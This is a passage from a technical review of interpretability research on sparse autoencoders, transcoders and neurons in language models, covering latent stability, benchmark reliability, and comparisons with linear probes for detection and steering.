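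Another fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. The share across the whole dictionary changed much less, remaining between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important latents looked unstable, but not why a third or more of all latents fail to recur.

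The dominant direction also inflates explained variance, since an SAE scores highly just by reconstructing that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

#### What counts as the same latent

All of these figures compare directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, point out that one could also compare when two latents are active, or what they do to the output, and that the answers can disagree. Even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or be active on exactly the same inputs with directions at right angles. If the layers after the SAE act linearly, the similarity between the effects of latents $j$ and $k$ is

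$$s_{\text{effect}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}} \cdot \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

The fraction measures how much the two are active together. The matrix $J$ converts a change in the activation into a change in the output, so the cosine compares the two directions' effects on the output. Two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if $J$ maps both to the same change in the output.

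A latent in one run may also correspond to several in another. If the second run divides the latent's activity equally among four, each has an activity similarity of only 0.5 with the original. A one-to-one comparison would make the latent look unstable, although the four together reproduce it. Delisle and Tan mention supporting evidence from a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which single latents often failed to recur but the spaces that groups of latents covered mostly did.

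#### Making the results repeatable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, would produce almost the same directions and latent values, apart from their order and sign. They prove that repeatable directions are not enough for this, because for some dictionaries two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well and still activate different latents on the same input.

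They made three changes to TopK. First, they let latents take negative values, so that the SAE doesn't need separate latents for a direction and its opposite. Then they added a penalty that pushes directions likely to be active together towards being at right angles to each other. Finally, they replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table shows how much the sets of active latents from two runs overlapped, where 1 means identical sets.

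| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (an image model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Right-angle penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full method is almost perfectly repeatable on the artificial data, but it does worse than plain TopK on both real models, even though it reconstructs their activations best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that it is hard to train. The simpler versions do improve on TopK, though by less. (TopK's poor result on this artificial data does not contradict its 99.9% in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. Features could have negative strengths here, which an ordinary TopK latent cannot represent.)

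If two training runs find different latents, at least one has missed something or divided it up differently. But even if every run found the same latents, those might not be the model's own features, because the runs could share a bias. Training for sparsity, for example, favours narrow latents and latents that combine several features, whichever random seed the researcher picks.

### Latents at the wrong level of detail

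In splitting, narrow latents replace a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for words that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L", so finding all words that begin with L requires both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a much less tidy case in GPT-2 small, where information about the position of a name in the "Mary and John" task is spread over at least ten latents. Most of them respond to separate small sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

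Transcoders have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" latent would be. They found none, and latents were less general in larger transcoders. They work around this by grouping related latents by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also found a case of absorption, like the earlier one with "Lily". One latent was active on most words beginning with "s", so "starts with S" seemed a good label, but it stayed off on "short", which had its own latent. I think this is worse than splitting, because the label has hidden exceptions, whereas separate latents for upper and lower case may reflect a distinction the model makes.

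Theory gives some reason to expect both splitting and absorption. *C²R* (2026) shows, for a simplified case with two latents, that L1 and TopK sparsity favour them over separate latents when the reconstruction is equally good. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a similar derivation of absorption covers only a narrow family of solutions, with perpendicular features of equal strength, and doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would absorb anything.

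Latents can also be too broad. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one that responds to both baked cookies and website cookies. When the SAE was trained with a penalty on latents that other latents could reconstruct, the two meanings got separate latents. One dictionary can be too fine in some places and too coarse in others, so researchers can't fix the level of detail just by changing the dictionary's size.

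### Problems with the standard benchmark

Researchers usually compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes the probing and editing tests above. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its measures and advises against using two of them:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male. The researcher removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
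- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of several professions. The researcher removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures whether it suffers more than the others.

When Chanin removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. He also tested SCR on artificial data, where he could build a perfect SAE from the true features. At the standard setting of 10 latents, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 latents removed, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score lower. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of about zero with that match.

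The other measures are better but often too noisy for the comparisons researchers want to make. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On nine measures, including some settings of SCR, TPP and probing, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this separated variants of one design poorly. Probing scores can also saturate. On artificial data, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on one version of the test, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

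This weakens many earlier claims of progress, because researchers often support a new design with small gains on these tests. A better SCR or TPP score is no longer a reason to think a design is better, and a small gain on another measure from a single training run may be luck. For example, Nelson and colleagues report that their full method scored 0.044 on TPP, compared with 0.043 for TopK. Chanin found that, at small settings, the TPP score of a single SAE typically varied by 16–39% when he repeated the test with another seed. The audit did not cover the benchmark's separate measure of absorption, so it does not weaken the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption.

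In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. Most scores count every latent equally, so an SAE can have a good average score even when the latents a researcher encounters most often are among its worst.

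### What a latent can still show, and what a missing one cannot

A particular latent may still correspond to something the model uses. A researcher can check whether it recurs with another seed, whether its label predicts activations on new passages better than a random control's label does, and whether changing it alters the output as expected. A latent that passes all three checks is a reasonable candidate for a feature, especially if it is common, because results on artificial data suggest that SAEs find common features best. It may not be more useful than a simple probe, however. The evidence does not support treating the whole dictionary as a list of the model's concepts.

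If an SAE has no latent for a concept, that is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. The SAE may never have learned one. Rare features have little effect on the loss, and Ameisen and colleagues say that even their dictionaries, with up to 30 million latents, are too small to cover every concept the model might know. The concept may also be split among latents whose labels don't mention it, or lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs, that part was 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

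Even if the dictionary contains a suitable latent, that latent can be inactive when the concept is present. This can happen because of absorption or because latents compete for a limited number of active places. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took latents that were active on a passage and checked whether they stayed active when the passage was reworded. They used TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and looked separately at rare latents, meaning those active 0.5–5% of the time. Rare latents stayed active 65% of the time with 32 places and 50% with 128, although reconstruction was better with 128.

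When an SAE allows more latents to be active at once, it admits some with low scores, which a small change in wording can push below the cutoff. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Some of the latents that dropped out may track the wording itself, so they should switch off when it changes. Others probably dropped out because other latents scored higher, even though the model still represented the concept. A researcher who finds no active latent for a concept can train a probe on the full activation, which still contains whatever the SAE left out.

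## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods for detection and steering

A latent can be useful without being one of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues' near-random dictionaries, for example, worked well for editing facts. A latent might also match a feature the model uses and still be no help in practice, because nobody needs to detect that feature or because other components compensate when a researcher removes it.

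Practical tests can still show whether SAEs are worth using. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some practical task easier. Researchers have mostly tested SAEs on detecting a concept in the activations and on steering, which means changing the activations to push the output towards a concept.

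### The simpler methods

The main rivals are two ways of finding a direction $w$ from labelled examples, meaning activations from texts that contain the concept and from texts that don't. The difference of means subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-})$$

A linear probe instead learns $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With either method, a high value of $w \cdot h$ indicates the concept, and replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ steers towards it with strength $\alpha$.

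A good direction for detection can be a poor one for steering. Suppose an activation is $(c + n,\ n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated variation. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept is (1, 0). The direction (1, −1) detects the concept better because it cancels the unrelated variation, leaving $(c + n) - n = c$. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second number, which doesn't depend on the concept.

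### Detecting a known concept

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful-looking passage. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources that used different tricks.

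The linear probe on the full activation did better on this unfamiliar data than detectors built from a few latents. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe can exploit any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, while a handful of meaningful latents should offer fewer such patterns. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where guessing would give 0.5. No single latent could separate even the training prompts properly. Detectors with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

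Part of the problem is that the SAEs discard relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation, the probe's AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.04–0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect SAE could fail here, though, if "harmful intent" is a mixture of many of the model's features rather than a simple combination of a few. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs for this job than against the latents being real features. It still contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

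Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 datasets on subjects from front-page headlines to logical entailment. If you try many SAE detectors and report whichever does best on the test data, some will win by luck, so they chose the method with the best score on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with five standard methods to choose from and once with SAE detectors added.

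With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Validation data is unreliable for choosing a detector when some training labels are wrong or the kind of text changes between training and testing, so the researchers compared an SAE detector directly with logistic regression, the usual linear probe. The probe did better on average in both cases.

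One of the failures shows how a good label can mislead. A latent labelled "living room" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was inactive on the French phrase, so it tracked something closer to an English expression than to the concept its label described.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAEs outperformed the other methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then made a similar improvement to the other methods by adding a probe that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*,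 they describe a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

### Steering and the dispute over AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on both detection and steering, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. The other methods learned each concept from up to 144 synthetic examples.

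For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples from a later experiment with the same scoring. When Gemma was steered towards alcohol and asked for "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The answer was rated 2, 2 and 1, so it scored 1.5. When Gemma was steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended Beijing. This answer was rated 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

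These are AxBench's average results. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

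Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow automatic labels are partly to blame for the SAEs' results. These labels explain most of the gap in detection, because choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917. But an SAE used this way needs the same examples as a probe, and a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. The latents that detected concepts better did not steer better, and the probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE.

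#### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that many of the latents in AxBench were the wrong kind for steering. Some latents mainly respond to the input and others mainly change the output, and few do both. To find the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction should make more likely, amplify the latent strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and look at whichever of those tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the output score is

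$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

minus the same quantity without the intervention, which is usually tiny. One latent that was active on the word "primary" had an output score near zero, and amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair scored 0.81, and at a suitable strength the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

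On the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues found that keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). They present the filtered scores as a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, which reported 0.191 and 0.140. Much of that improvement came from other changes, because they used a different judge and a different sample of instructions, and their unfiltered scores were already higher than AxBench's.

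The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts. It therefore measures steering only for the latents that passed. Someone who needs a particular concept may find that its latent failed.

Output scores may not be the best filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token probabilities, which improved steering by 52.5% over output scores across three models. A latent's interpretability only weakly predicted its usefulness, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Among the latents selected this way, the correlation disappeared.

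#### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag. After discarding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength more carefully, with 20 responses at each of 20 strengths for every latent, whereas AxBench had used five instructions and 14 strengths. (They describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.)

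On several forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so good labels based on when a latent was active could predict its effect after all. The method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were different and often more awkward. Prompting did clearly better on the new, simpler concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Arad and colleagues likewise compared their results with AxBench's published scores for rival methods, without running those methods under their own judge.

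Prompting remains well ahead in all three studies, but the replies show that AxBench underestimated SAEs and that a well-chosen latent can come close to light fine-tuning on some concepts. It is less clear that SAEs beat a difference of means, which needs only a modest set of examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 when computed from the activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. The researchers applied the two at different layers, though, so the latents may not account for the whole gap.

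### Finding a concept nobody has named

In all of these detection and steering comparisons, the researcher supplies a known concept. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is why SAEs do badly in them. They point out that most of the positive results for SAEs come from discovery, where the researcher is trying to find the concept.

A probe cannot do this by itself because it needs labelled examples of the concept. To train a probe for "asks the user to clarify", someone must already suspect that this behaviour matters and collect responses with and without it. A researcher with an SAE can run two collections of text through a model, find the latents whose activity differs most between them, and read those latents' labels. Each label suggests a difference to check on new text.

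*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE latents to compare the responses of different chatbots. It found, for example, that Grok-4 asked users for more context or detail much more often than GPT-5 did, a difference of 45.6 points. Social scientists have started to use SAEs in a similar way. Searching for differences like this produces many hypotheses, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends checking them afterward with formal statistical tests.

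Smith and colleagues made a similar discovery while preparing their harmful-intent data. One of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training their final detectors. The SAE therefore probably contributed to the linear probe's success, since the probe might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

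Simpler methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries as SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE latent for punctuation could distinguish the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then trained an ordinary probe on the same task, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and found that it also responded most to punctuation. So a probe can help a researcher find out what separates two labelled groups. But it gives only one unnamed direction, which may combine several differences, while an SAE gives a list of separate candidates, often already labelled.

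When researchers use an SAE to learn about a dataset, the latents don't need to be the model's own features. Smith and colleagues note that, for this purpose, researchers can use an SAE trained on one model to examine data meant for another. A latent that reliably picks out question marks is enough to expose a flaw in a dataset, regardless of how the model represents questions.

### Latents for operations as well as concepts

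*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) describes another reason why a latent can be important to the model's computation but hard to steer with. Some latents correspond to a particular piece of information, such as the country a city is in, and others to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever the word is.

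To find latents of the second kind, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B tasks whose answers depend entirely on the prompt. In one, the prompt contains a random sequence of words such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", and the model later has to complete "attorney impair georgia all berry". In another, the model has to learn which made-up label goes with which group of random words. The researchers kept latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. Since the answers differ between examples, such a latent is unlikely to stand for any one of them.

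These latents affected the model's performance. Removing nine of them from a TopK SAE cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was often smaller, particularly for ReLU SAEs. On the copying task, removing five latents from a ReLU SAE left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

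Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time in many different prompts and recorded the change in the logits, $\Delta_i$, for each of $n$ prompts. One of their measures is the average similarity between these changes:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value near 1 means that the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time, as steering usually assumes. Few latents of either kind did this. The effects of operation latents mostly scattered, as expected if removing a copying latent lowers the logit of "enlarged" in one prompt and of some other word in the next. Latents for facts about cities had more orderly effects, but these usually spread over several directions. A latent always adds the same direction to the residual stream, but later layers process it differently depending on the rest of the prompt.

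Before choosing a latent to steer with, a researcher should measure its effect on many varied prompts. An output score comes from a single prompt and a fixed list of tokens, so it could overestimate a latent whose effect changes with context and would probably rule out a copying latent. The best latent for making a model talk about a topic is one that favours the same words in every prompt. To test whether a model relies on certain latents for copying, it is better to remove the whole group and measure how often the model still copies correctly.

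## Whether neurons need to be decomposed at all

SAEs and transcoders replace a model's own units with learned ones. Researchers train these replacements, and accept the errors they introduce, largely because individual MLP neurons seem to respond to too many unrelated things to interpret. In 2026 several groups tested that premise on current language models, and much of what they found is evidence against it.

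### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a layer with two neurons has enough room for two features, but if it stores them along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues used toy models to show why a network might benefit from superposition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their result as a way to store as much information as possible when features are rarely active. A single number is enough to show the idea. Suppose a network has to store two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, in one hidden number:

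$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

This works unless both features are active, when $h$ is 0 and the network loses both values. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, both are active on one input in 10,000. Reserving the number for $x_1$ would lose $x_2$ on one input in 100. If each is active half the time, sharing has no advantage, because it loses two values on a quarter of inputs, while reserving loses one value on half of them.

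Toy models show that superposition can help a network, but they don't show that trained language models use it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes somewhat closer to showing this. It builds a language model in which only a fixed number of neurons fire at a time, each with a readable meaning, and then trains an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the model's MLP layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. But the dense layer had to copy a layer made of separate units, and ordinary training may not create the same pressure to represent so many units.

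Studies of neurons in real language models were also discouraging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined a one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues for the opposite view.

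In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with a baseline that zeroed all neuron activations below a threshold. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better and kept the model's predictions closer to the original. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives polysemanticity as the reason to look for units beyond single neurons.

### The two poles of a neuron

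Most recent language models have gated neurons. Each one computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing $g$ through a function called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into nearly zero, so $g$ acts as a gate. If $g = 3$, the activation is 5.7 when $u = 2$ and −5.7 when $u = −2$. If $g = −3$, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of $u$.

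A positive activation adds some amount of the neuron's fixed output vector $w$ to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and they also respond to different inputs. When the gate is wide open, $a$ is roughly

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big]$$

The positive pole therefore responds to a large $g + u$ and the negative pole to a large $g - u$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) notes that the input directions for the two poles are nearly at right angles, so the poles can have unrelated functions. Counting poles instead of neurons makes such a neuron look like two clean units rather than one mixed one. The distinction hardly matters for GPT-2, whose neurons are not gated and have activations that barely go below zero.

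### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit made of neurons has to be larger than one made of SAE latents. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured the logit difference between the right verb ("are") and the wrong one ("is"). They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference, kept the neurons that contributed most, and set the rest to their average activations.

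About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the logit difference on held-out sentences. Averaging out those neurons and keeping the rest removed nearly all of it. SAE circuits of the same size did no better, even though they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit.

Two choices made the neurons competitive. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual way of estimating contributions with one that holds certain nonlinear quantities, such as attention weights, at their values on the prompt. With the usual estimate, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

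This method selects neurons by their estimated contribution, so a weakly active neuron can stay in the circuit, while a strongly active one can drop out if it has nothing to do with the verb. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues only tried removing neurons by activation and never ran their tracing method on neurons. But the tasks also differed, since the thresholded neurons had to replace the MLP layers on all kinds of text, while the 200 neurons only had to account for the model's choice between two verb forms.

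A small circuit can still consist of unreadable neurons. To see whether the neurons in their circuits were readable, Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. When they suppressed "Texas", for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. They chose the 23 neurons by hand and set the strength of the change separately for each group, so the result shows that some of the 257 neurons are readable but doesn't establish that most are.

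### Reading neurons one at a time

The boldest claims come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Goodfire has an interest in concluding that neural networks are easy to read, so independent replications matter more than usual.

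Cammarata's estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A single job can cover several patterns. In his main example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. He calls this recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of what looks like polysemanticity.

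He argues against a standard cut-off for weak activations and says that the share of poles with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Among strong activations in the sets he examined most closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and he presents these numbers as a rough guide. A person or a language model looking for a common theme can probably find one in many collections of passages, so the figures need to be compared with those for random directions.

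Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence that first persuaded researchers of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car detector fed into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was using spare capacity in the dog neurons to store "car" so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads out that combination of dog neurons.

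His retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. After he added later improvements in network design, without changing the size or the training data, he judged 99–100% of them easily interpretable. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind. Superposition doesn't easily explain this, because it would predict more mixing of unrelated things in a smaller network.

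Results from other image models are less encouraging. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older classifier, neurons explained the network's behaviour less well than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and were harder for people to understand. This could be another case of an old design producing messy neurons, but it shows that readable neurons are not guaranteed.

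#### Describing and predicting

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, relies less on judging whether a neuron has one job. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped activations that work in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This part of the study includes random directions as a baseline.

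Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The descriptions passed three tests:

- A language model could use them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a removed neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could repair.
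- A language model could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the rest of the model depends on. Random text is an easy contrast for the first test, because a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from one about tax law than from one about Utah.

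### The replies

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed per token with the same 2.9% rise in loss allowed. Ordinary dense models needed far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families.

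They also object to how Tigges and colleagues counted neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and the original test left it untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of the neurons it was using. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of computer code, from a few neurons in each of 12 models. A single neuron in the best expert often did almost as well as a larger set, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. But they tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent it. If a router sends an expert mostly computer code, a neuron there can look specific to one programming symbol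 because the expert receives no other input that would activate it.

inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method, without using the router, made the neurons look almost as selective. They have not repeated this on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) raises a different concern, that descriptions might work only on familiar kinds of text. The author asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, malicious requests and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The concern also applies to the removal test, because a 2.9% average rise in loss could hide a much larger rise on rare text.

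### How much transcoders add

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who both have ties to Anthropic, found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. They examined 13 open transcoders and counted a latent as a copy if its read and write directions both closely matched those of one neuron pole. Copies were a minority of the latents but produced over half of latent activity in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

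The copies were also the latents most likely to recur when training was repeated. When the researchers trained a transcoder with about 32,000 latents twice on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 latents appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, not many more than the layer's 20,480 poles. Slightly under half of those 22,000 latents were copies.

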